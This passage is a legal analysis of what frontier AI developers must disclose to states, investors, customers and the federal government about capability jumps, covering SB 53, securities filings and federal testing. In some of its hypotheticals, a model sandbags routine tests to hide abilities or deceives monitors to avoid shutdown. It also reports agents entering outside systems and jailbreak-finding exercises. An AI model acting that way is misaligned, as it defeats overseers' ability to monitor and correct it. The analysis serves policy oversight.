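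Other incidents fit the fourth category even less well. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that her company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs after OpenAI's disclosure. It found three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems because a test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. By her account the models believed they were still inside the exercise, so it is hard to say that they were deceiving their developer. At least one of the models was not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with non-frontier models but does not require them to.

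Anthropic ran this review because OpenAI had made its own incident public. A confidential report to Cal OES might not have prompted it. But a voluntary system depends on companies choosing to disclose incidents. Mission Local reported that Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. Governor Newsom's advisers have since recommended wider incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

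### Summaries of internal-use assessments

In the second confidential report, a large frontier developer must summarize for the state "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its own use of its frontier models, whether or not an incident has occurred. The report is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the alternative schedule and informs Cal OES in writing, while in New York the office must agree to it.

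This summary is more likely than anything else the state laws require to alert a government to a capability jump while the model is still in-house. If a company assesses whether a model that can do AI research might escape its control, it must summarize that assessment for the state even if it concludes that the risk is low, because the duty covers "any" assessment. But it doesn't have to send the full assessment, and neither California nor New York specifies how detailed the summary must be. The duty probably doesn't cover an assessment of what outsiders might do with the model after release, because that risk doesn't result from internal use.

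If a developer makes no assessment, the provision, read by itself, gives it nothing to summarize. The state could argue that a duty to report every three months makes little sense unless developers are assessing something, but the word "any" fits the developer's reading better. The statute also doesn't require developers to give notice that they made no assessments during the period. An office that receives nothing may not know whether the company forgot to report or didn't look for danger in the first place.

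The published framework partly closes this gap, because it must cover internal use and the developer must comply with it. If a developer promises in its framework to do an assessment every six months, it can't lawfully skip one. But the statute sets no minimum frequency or method, so a developer could promise to assess a model "when appropriate", and it would be hard to prove that it had broken that promise.

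Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only when it carries out an assessment, and no minimum standard applies to assessments, it has a reason to do fewer of them or to do them less rigorously. This is a real weakness, though perhaps not a fatal one, because developers have their own reasons to learn what their models can do, and the public can see a suspiciously thin framework. The larger danger may be that a company studies a model carefully but calls the result a research memo rather than an assessment of catastrophic risk.

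### Who can see the reports

California exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from its Public Records Act, so a journalist can't force Cal OES to release them. The legislature justified the exemption by finding that the documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. CalMatters (2025) observed that the law's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility". New York also exempts both kinds of report from its public-records law, and the exemption still applies when its office passes a report to another government body.

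An exemption of this sort usually lets an agency withhold a document but doesn't bar it from speaking publicly about the subject. Cal OES could probably warn the public about an incident in its own words, but no provision requires it to, even if the danger is serious. A warning based on an internal-use summary would be harder to issue, because Cal OES must restrict those summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

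The rules on sharing between agencies also differ for incident reports and internal-use summaries. In California, Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because these summaries are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security. A state office might learn of a surprising advance in automated AI research and have no clear power to tell the federal officials best able to judge it.

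From January 2027, New York's office will be able to share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies at its discretion. A federal agency could therefore learn about an unreleased model from New York even if California had not shared the same information, but the public would still have no right to see it.

The public may get an annual report. Starting on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. New York's office must do the same from 2028. Neither statute expressly requires the office to publish the annual report, but the exemption for developers' reports doesn't cover it, so people can probably obtain it on request.

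The offices' public reports may not contain much. The offices must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Few companies are large frontier developers, so even an anonymous description of an unusual incident could reveal which company was involved, and an office may have to be vague to protect anonymity. California's report also covers only incidents, not internal-use summaries, so if developers have reported no incidents, the office will have nothing to aggregate. New York's office has more freedom, since it may add any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

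Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether companies are obeying the law, because a company that has sent no summaries can look the same as one that has sent them all on time. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### What employees may tell the authorities

An employee who knows about a dangerous model may be able to tell the authorities even when the company has no duty to. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or from preventing those disclosures by contract. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition clearly includes a member of the safety team who works on such risks. It may not include the researcher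 who first notices a jump in capability, or an accountant who hears about it from a colleague.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the bill wanted. California's older whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53. But this protection doesn't help much with a capability jump, because building a more capable model without disclosing it usually breaks no law.

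The statute also limits who may receive the disclosure:

- the state Attorney General
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Reporters and the general public are not on the list, so this section doesn't protect an employee who posts the information online, and a confidentiality agreement might still bind them.

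Within those limits, the protection is fairly strong. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and can make a losing company pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. At least quarterly, they must share the reports with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

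The rules restrict what an employer may do to its staff, but they don't create public notice. Employees don't have to come forward, and the Attorney General doesn't have to publish what they disclose. The public-records exemption also covers employees' reports. From January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual summary of these reports for the Legislature and the Governor, again anonymized and aggregated.

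Illinois has gone further on internal reporting by whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's amended act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on more general employment law.

### The three cases under the confidential reporting rules

In the research case, the company has no critical safety incident to report, because the model's ability to do AI research has not hurt anyone and its open use involves no deception. The answer could change if the model had hidden its ability by deliberately doing badly on the company's routine tests, and staff discovered this months later. This could count as deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit deception. If the deception also demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk, the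 company would have to report it in California within 15 days. But the report would be about the deception, and it could describe the underlying ability in a sentence.

Otherwise the state would learn of the model only if the company had assessed the catastrophic risk from using it internally. A company that took recursive self-improvement seriously would probably have done this assessment, and would then send a summary to Cal OES. A member of the safety team could also report the matter to the Attorney General, but the model being astonishingly good at research would not be sufficient grounds by itself. The employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger or violated the act.

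In the encryption case, the discovery of the weakness is not an incident, so neither the 15-day nor the 24-hour deadline applies, even though millions of people may be at risk. If the model later used the weakness to steal more than $1 billion without human oversight, the company would have to report the theft, but only after it had happened. The company might also reasonably conclude that a well-guarded model used only by its own staff poses little catastrophic risk from internal use, and its summary could say so without mentioning the broken encryption. Even if the summary mentioned it, Cal OES would have no clear power under SB 53 to pass the document to federal cybersecurity officials, let alone to the banks that need to replace their systems.

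In the sentience case, the tests trigger neither report, because a model's suffering is not bodily injury to a person and an assessment of its welfare is not an assessment of catastrophic risk. An employee who took the results to the Attorney General would probably have no protection under SB 53 unless they also revealed a danger to people or a violation of the act. If the model deceived its monitors to avoid being shut down, and this showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, the company would have to report the deception, but it could leave out the tests that suggested the model might have feelings about being shut down.

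## What investors and customers must be told

A report to a state office does not inform the public, but a developer may also owe information to its investors and customers. Their rights to information are older than the state AI laws. A listed company's filings are public, so securities law could plausibly make a capability jump public before any release.

### When a fact is material

Most duties to investors cover only material facts. The U.S. Supreme Court explained how to judge whether an uncertain event is material in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). The company, Basic, publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger, although it had been in talks with another company since 1976. In December 1978 its board approved an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold their stock for less after the first denial sued the company.

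The Court rejected Basic's argument that merger talks don't matter to investors until the two sides have agreed on a price and a structure. Whether a reasonable investor would consider a possible event important depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company. By the same reasoning, an AI developer can't dismiss a discovery as immaterial just because testing is unfinished.

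Suppose that a developer is worth $200 billion and faces three possible events:

| Possible event | Probability | Change in the company's value | Probability × change | Share of the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model automates AI research and raises future sales | 10% | $60 billion gain | $6 billion | 3% |
| A customer cancels a contract | 90% | $50 million loss | $45 million | 0.02% |
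| A model causes a catastrophe that destroys the company | 0.1% | $200 billion loss | $200 million | 0.1% |

The research model is probably material even though it will most likely fail, while the almost certain loss of the contract probably isn't. Courts don't literally multiply an event's probability by its magnitude. The SEC's staff has also warned companies not to rely on a percentage alone.

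The calculation makes the catastrophe look small because it counts only what shareholders could lose. An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams points out that, under limited liability, they can never lose more than they invested. A disaster that killed millions of people would therefore count the same as an ordinary bankruptcy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, remarks that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's stock and bonds would perform identically. A court might still find a small risk of catastrophe material, since investors may care about more than their returns. But materiality depends on what matters to an investment decision, which can be very different from what matters to everyone else.

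### Silence and half-truths

As *Macquarie* shows, the main antifraud rule often lets a company withhold even a material fact. In *Basic*, the Court treated "no comment" as generally equivalent to silence. The company in that case was sued because it had denied being in merger talks.

Half-truths are harder to avoid than outright denials, because a warning can become misleading once the thing it warns about happens. In 2018 Google found that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors that such problems could occur, and in its next two quarterly reports it told them that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in *In re Alphabet* (2021) that shareholders could pursue a fraud claim, because a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has come true.

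Anthropic seems to have drafted its 2026 share prospectus with this problem in mind. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the company begins the first risk factor by admitting that its models "have in the past behaved, and may in the future behave" in unintended ways. By the same logic, a company that warns in its filings that future models might automate AI research has good reason to rewrite the warning once one of its models does so.

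### What a listed company must file

A company must file a registration statement with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. The statement must describe the business, its finances and the material factors that make the investment risky. Section 11 of the Securities Act is stricter about omissions than the rule in *Macquarie*. It lets investors sue if the statement left out a material fact that SEC rules required, even if the omission made nothing else in it misleading.

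After listing, the company files an annual report on Form 10-K and quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. The annual report must cover material risks, known trends likely to affect results and, if material to the business as a whole, the status of new products in development. A capability jump could fall under any of these headings, but the company could wait until the next report and then describe the jump in general terms.

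Companies tend to write about AI in general terms. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which 56 percent of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk in their 2024 annual reports. It also cites academic research that found only boilerplate on AI risks in the reports of companies such as Netflix and Salesforce.

**Form 8-K** is for news that can't wait for the next regular report, and a company usually has four business days to file it. The form's fixed list of items includes major contracts, bankruptcy, acquisitions, financial results, a change of auditor and the departure of directors or top executives. No item covers a discovery about what the company's own model can do. Item 8.01 lets a company report any other event it considers important, but this is optional.

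Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 filings about AI that 1,741 companies made on this form between November 2022 and September 2025. Nearly all concerned commercial matters, such as licensing deals, purchases of computing power and financial results.

Item 1.05, which covers material cybersecurity incidents, is the closest to AI safety. The four days begin only when the company decides that an incident is material, but the company may not unreasonably delay that decision. The U.S. Attorney General can postpone the filing if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

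The public could learn more under this item than under California's AI law, SB 53, if a spy stole the weights of a listed developer's best model. The developer would have to announce the theft once it judged the theft material, even if no one was hurt. SB 53 treats such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. But the developer wouldn't have to reveal in the filing what the stolen model could do. The item also covers only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data, so it probably wouldn't apply if a listed developer's agents broke into another company's systems.

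**Selective disclosure** can also force a company to make a public statement. Under the SEC's Regulation FD, a listed company that gives material information to certain investors or analysts must also give it to the public, at the same time if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it was accidental. The rule exempts disclosures to people who have agreed to keep the information confidential. If an executive told a fund manager about an unreleased model, the company might therefore have to announce it.

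Stock exchanges impose the nearest thing to a general duty of public notice. Nasdaq's Listing Rule 5250(b)(1) requires a listed company to promptly disclose any material information that would reasonably be expected to affect the value of its shares, and Nasdaq's guidance mentions new products and discoveries. An AI breakthrough likely to bring in billions of dollars in sales would seem to qualify.

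But the guidance also lets a company keep quiet about material events in unusual circumstances, for example when it can keep them secret and an announcement would harm its legitimate business aims. A developer with a competitive reason to keep a model secret could easily make that argument, so it could probably postpone disclosure, at least until word leaked out. Nasdaq enforces the disclosure rule itself, by halting trading or starting to delist the company, and investors generally can't sue over a violation.

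### Privately held developers

These filing duties mostly don't apply to a company that has never offered shares to the public, although the rules against fraud do. AI developers can stay private for a long time. As Strauss and colleagues explain, a company with 500 shareholders of record once had to register with the SEC, which helped push Google and Facebook to go public. In 2012 Congress raised the threshold to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or income. Employees who received their shares as pay don't count, and an investment vehicle that pools many people's money counts as one shareholder.

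A private developer may still have to share what it knows with the people it trades shares with. In 2011 the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, a family-controlled maker of skin treatments, for buying back shares from its employees at prices it allegedly knew were far too low. The SEC put the employees' losses at more than $110 million. Under *Chiarella*, a company has a relationship of trust with its shareholders, so it must tell them what it knows or refrain from trading with them. The same duty would apply to a developer that bought back its employees' shares the week after an extraordinary discovery. The developer could comply by telling those employees in confidence or by postponing the purchase, and the public would not hear about the discovery in either case.

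### Anthropic's prospectus

In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet a threshold in its own safety policy. This is the closest real event to the research case, and it shows how much a share sale can lead a company to disclose.

On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. The SEC allows this if the company publishes the documents at least 15 days before presenting the offering to investors. SEC staff could therefore read drafts for almost five months before the public saw Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26.

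The October version warned in general terms that Anthropic's growing use of AI in research might make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safety work, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

On November 2 Anthropic filed an amendment, mainly to add its third-quarter accounts, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The company was also more specific than before, stating that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

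The next amendment, on November 10, treated the threshold as met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report based on Gizmodo's coverage. The policy applies when the company either observes or expects a speed-up equivalent to a doubling of its baseline rate of progress. Anthropic said that it had relied on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. (Between the two amendments, the outside evaluator METR had published its own estimate of the speed-up.)

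Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the November 10 amendment also gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share. Investors therefore had this information before they bought. Trading began on November 19.

Securities law almost certainly required Anthropic to tell investors something about how AI was changing its research. Faster progress could transform the company's sales, and meeting the threshold could bring new safety measures that cost money or delay products. thezvi goes further and reads the prospectus as putting self-improving AI at the core of the business plan, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. On that reading, AI's effect on the company's research was plainly material.

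It is less clear that the law required Anthropic to mention the threshold. A company with no such policy would have had no threshold to report and might have complied with a warning as general as the one in October. But Anthropic had much less freedom once it had written that it "may imminently meet" the definition. Section 11 applies to a registration statement as it stands on the day it takes effect. If Anthropic had concluded by then that it had met the threshold but left the old wording in place, it would have been presenting as a possibility something it believed had already happened, which can be misleading under *Alphabet*.

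Anthropic chose to sell shares to the public, which created the duty. It also chose to adopt a policy with this threshold, to define the threshold so that an expectation was enough to meet it, and to name it in the filing.

SEC staff may have influenced the wording, since they often ask companies to expand or clarify their discussion of risk. But National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, which compares drafts to find changes that might reflect such requests, cautions that some revisions reflect only new events or management's own decisions. The SEC releases its comment letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, so in early December outsiders could not yet check whether its staff had asked about the threshold.

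The public learned that Anthropic expected research to accelerate sharply, but not which model was responsible, what that model could do or when staff first noticed. The SEC did not confirm the statement either. The cover of the prospectus carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of its contents. The statement was also easy to miss, as Mint counted 88 risk factors over 93 pages. SEC rules require a summary when the risk section is longer than 15 pages, and Anthropic's had 18 points, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*.

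Readers disagreed about how candid the prospectus was. A columnist in the L.A. Times thought it remarkable how hard Anthropic had worked to warn investors about catastrophe (*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026), while thezvi thought the company had played down the danger and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Both reactions make sense. The warnings are startling for a company selling shares, but Anthropic was writing for investors and described most dangers in terms of how they might affect its business.

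The rules for share sales also discourage companies from explaining the warnings in a prospectus. When the L.A. Times columnist asked Anthropic about its prospectus, the company declined to comment, citing the SEC's quiet-period rules, which restrict what a company may say while it is selling shares.

The Common Dreams article goes a little too far in arguing that such warnings do nothing for the public, which bears the risk without having agreed to it. Anyone could read the filing for free, and news outlets in several countries reported on it. But the article is right about the SEC's limited role. The agency can delay an offering, but it can't block one on the grounds that the business is dangerous.

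### A proposed item for AI incidents

Strauss and colleagues propose adding an item on material AI incidents to Form 8-K, modeled on the cybersecurity rule. Their examples are systematic model failures, major outages, errors that force a company to compensate or assist many customers, and the loss of an essential model supplied by another company. *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) also lists significant changes to safety guardrails.

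The proposal also includes a section on AI in the annual Form 10-K, SEC guidance on what is material, and more enforcement against companies that exaggerate their use of AI. To cover private developers, it would make it harder for a company to raise large sums without registering, for example by counting the individual investors behind a pooled vehicle and narrowing the exemption for employees' shares.

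Strauss and colleagues' best evidence is the cybersecurity rule. They judge that companies adapted to it without much trouble and now report hacks faster and in a more comparable form. Investors also want better information. They filed 7 class actions over misleading statements about AI in 2023, 14 in 2024, and 12 in 2025 by the time Strauss and colleagues were writing.

But the new item would probably not cover a capability jump, because the proposal is meant to track effects on a company's operations, customers and finances, not "an abstract AI capability". Strauss and O'Reilly think the risks worth disclosing come from competition for markets, not from rogue models.

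This has an advantage, because companies, investors and judges already know how to argue about materiality, while there is no agreed measure of a capability jump. But materiality is wider than the proposed list of incidents. Under *Basic*, an event that might happen can be material now, before it has affected operations or customers. An item that followed *Basic* more closely would also cover discoveries likely to change the company's value, though many developers would object that it would make them announce their research to competitors.

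### The Microsoft and OpenAI clause

A contract can require a company to disclose a breakthrough to its business partner. The best-known example is the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, which for years included special terms for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Originally, OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's license covered only technology from before that point. These terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

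In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032, including models developed after AGI. A verified declaration would still have some consequences. For example, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft.

The companies changed the agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technological progress. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive license through 2032. A declaration of AGI therefore no longer appears to have the financial consequences that made the clause famous.

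None of the contract terms that OpenAI and Microsoft have published required OpenAI to announce AGI to the public, though the full contract is not public. A declaration of AGI would have changed what Microsoft received under the contract, so Microsoft was the party that needed to know. The public might have learned of it indirectly, because Microsoft is a listed company and might have had to tell its investors if a declaration had ended a contract worth billions of dollars to it. Microsoft's filing would have described the change in the contract, but not necessarily what the new system could do.

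### Deceiving or endangering customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. An omission can be deceptive too, such as advertising a model's safeguards without mentioning a known way around them. According to a Reuters explainer carried by CNA, the FTC could act against a company for concealing known security weaknesses or making inaccurate claims about safeguards.

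As in securities law, complete silence is usually not deceptive. The FTC took this position in *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors that could spray burning fuel when the driver loosened the fuel cap. The manufacturer had known of the danger for years without adequately warning its customers. The Commission found that this silence was not deceptive but was still an unfair practice, because it caused serious injuries that customers could not reasonably avoid and that a warning could have prevented at low cost.

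Unfairness is therefore the more promising basis for a duty to disclose, because the FTC doesn't need to find a misleading statement. It must still show that the practice has caused consumers substantial injury or is likely to. The tractors were already on farms, so they endangered customers in a way that a model only the developer's staff can use does not. The FTC might still try to act if the model were likely to escape and harm customers.

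The FTC is examining how AI developers have handled safety. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed subpoenaing both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

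The FTC can subpoena internal test results that a company would never have published, but federal law generally requires the agency to keep such material confidential during an investigation. The public may learn more if the FTC files a complaint or announces a settlement. Even then, it would get the FTC's account of a possible violation, which might come long after the company made the discovery.

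Under state product liability law, a company may be liable for failure to warn if a reasonable warning about its product would have prevented an injury. In many states the duty continues after the sale, so a seller that learns of a serious danger may have to warn the people at risk if it can identify and reach them. This matters for AI because developers may find out late what a model can do. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus, as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, that it may not discover emergent capabilities until after it has deployed a model.

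Courts have not settled whether an AI service counts as a product. Strauss and colleagues describe a May 2025 ruling in which a federal judge let a lawsuit against Character.AI and Google proceed over a teenager's suicide, which a chatbot had allegedly encouraged. Such claims require an injury, and the duty is to warn users or others the product endangers. A company that has never supplied its model to anyone has no product in circulation to warn about.

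**Data breaches.** State breach laws cover only certain kinds of personal information, and some require companies to notify regulators as well as the people affected. Federal laws add duties for some companies in industries such as healthcare and finance. These notices can become public, as in California, where the Attorney General posts notices of breaches that affect more than 500 residents. But the notices are about exposed information, so a company could report that a hacker had obtained customers' addresses without mentioning that the hacker was an AI model with unprecedented abilities.

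### The three cases for a private and a listed company

**The research case.** A private company can use the model without telling anyone outside the company. If it raises money while it has the model, it must not lie to the new investors. If it buys shares from existing shareholders, it must first tell them anything material or call off the purchase. It can have these investors and shareholders sign confidentiality agreements. Its customers have no claim to the information, since they are not using the model and the model has not injured them.

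A listed company is in a more difficult position, because a model that can do most of the work of AI research is very likely to be material. Form 8-K doesn't require an announcement, and the company could probably use Nasdaq's exception to wait. But if the model began to change the company's costs, products or expected growth, the company would probably have to discuss those changes in its next quarterly or annual report. Selling new shares would raise the issue sooner. The company would probably give public notice within months, in a sentence such as "AI increasingly contributes to our research", and might say nothing about what the model can do.

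In the encryption case, the discovery could put millions of people at risk without being material to the company. If a private developer found the weakness, securities law would not require it to tell the banks that rely on the encryption, because they are not its investors. A listed developer would have to consider how the discovery affected its own business. It might expect new sales of security services, or lawsuits if the method leaked, and either could be material. If it reasonably expected neither, it could stay silent even though other companies stood to lose billions. Item 1.05 would not apply, because discovering a weakness is not an intrusion into the company's systems.

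Consumer law would apply to either company if it made a claim about the encryption. Suppose it advertises a chat service as "protected by unbreakable encryption" and then learns that its own model can break that encryption. The company could no longer honestly run the advertisement, but it could simply withdraw it. Staying silent about a danger to existing users might still be unfair under *International Harvester* if an attack on them was likely.

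Many data breach laws exempt encrypted data unless the thief also took the key. A company that lost encrypted records last year may have had no duty to notify anyone, and the discovery that an AI model can now read those records would not clearly create one.

In the sentience case, the tests probably have no effect on a private company's duties unless it makes a misleading statement about them to investors or customers. For a listed company, whether the tests are material depends on their possible consequences for the business. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that Anthropic's prospectus raises the question of whether its models "possess or could develop forms of sentience or moral status". Anthropic told investors that wide acceptance of AI sentience could lead to regulation and public pressure that restricted its operations. It also disclosed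 internal debate on the subject. NDTV Profit adds that Anthropic gave model welfare as one reason it might keep old models running, which would use computing capacity that it could otherwise sell.

Even a small chance of losing the right to sell a main product could be material under *Basic*. But inconclusive tests might not change that chance much, because a legislature or a court would have to act on them first. The company would face more legal risk if it had already told investors that sentience was only a distant possibility, since strong new evidence could make that statement a half-truth. It would face a similar risk with customers if it advertised a companion chatbot as having no feelings and customers cared whether that was true. In either case, the company could correct or withdraw its statement without publishing the tests.

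## What the federal government learns, and whether it must tell the public

SEC filings are public, but federal agencies also learn about AI models privately. During 2024, the government could demand information from developers about models still in training. Since January 2025, it has relied mostly on what companies choose to share. No law required the government to tell the public about a jump in AI capabilities in either period.

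### The reporting order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from every company developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). The term roughly means a large, general-purpose model that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industry to judge whether it can support the national defense.

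Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number that the state laws later used. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the models' weights, and how they protected those
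- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for ways to misuse or break a model

At first, the red-team results had to include any tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

Under this order, training a model triggered the duty to report it, even if the developer planned never to release it and it had caused no harm. The order therefore came closer to covering the three test cases than any state law does now.

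In January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). A company planning a training run above 10^26 operations in the next six months would have had to notify BIS every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. The questions could have covered any risk that raised national security concerns, so BIS could have asked whether a model was able to do AI research.

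A company that no longer had training of this kind to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. California's law has no such requirement. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

The public would have learned very little from these reports. BIS wanted the reports so that the defense industry could use the new models and prepare for enemies who had them. The Defense Production Act prohibits the government from publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. A president could therefore have made an alarming report public but had no duty to do so.

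BIS never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A later president could probably order similar reports because the power to demand them comes from the statute, but Congress must periodically renew that part of it.

### Voluntary testing agreements

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the federal government's AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after their public release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. The institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

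CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had already renegotiated its first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Developers may give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains. Tests can underestimate what a model is able to do if it refuses dangerous requests.

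CAISI may therefore learn of a jump in a model's capabilities weeks before the public does. But companies don't have to sign an agreement, and tests before deployment are of little use if a company never plans to deploy the model. The Congressional Research Service says that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

NIST can choose whether to publish what it finds. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems, including Meta's Llama, at a NIST-run exercise in Virginia. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. NIST had not published the report on the exercise by August 2025, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming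 Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

That report covered weaknesses in existing AI systems, and company representatives had attended the exercise. A report on an unreleased model would contain more commercial secrets, so an agency would have more reasons to withhold it.

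### The federal response to Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the model's skill at finding old, overlooked flaws in important software raised fears about what criminals could do with it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* gives this as background to Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2.

The White House order told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can then volunteer to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and to work with the government to choose those partners.

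The government may still miss important models. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the definition of a covered model is too narrow. The 30 days count back from a planned release to partners, so a developer with no such plan has no deadline for approaching the government. The benchmark measures hacking, so a model that is brilliant at AI research but mediocre at hacking might not qualify.

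The administration finalized the details of its framework for testing AI models by early August but kept them confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even confirm that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that the company had submitted its Astra model. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, urged the White House to publish the framework.

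Semafor's *View*, a column from August, accepts that secrecy does not inspire confidence, since nobody tests cars or medicines by secret methods. But it argues that the government doesn't yet have much to hide, because private companies know more about AI safety than officials do. It describes the reviews mainly as a way to give the government a head start on what is coming.

Publishing the hacking tests could help attackers and would make it easier for developers to train for them, which are good reasons to keep the tests secret. They are weaker reasons to hide which models crossed the threshold, and hiding that could leave the public knowing less than officials about what is coming.

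The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standard independently. That would probably make the reviews more reliable, but government agencies would still make the final decision, and the proposal does not require them to announce it.

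### What the public can request

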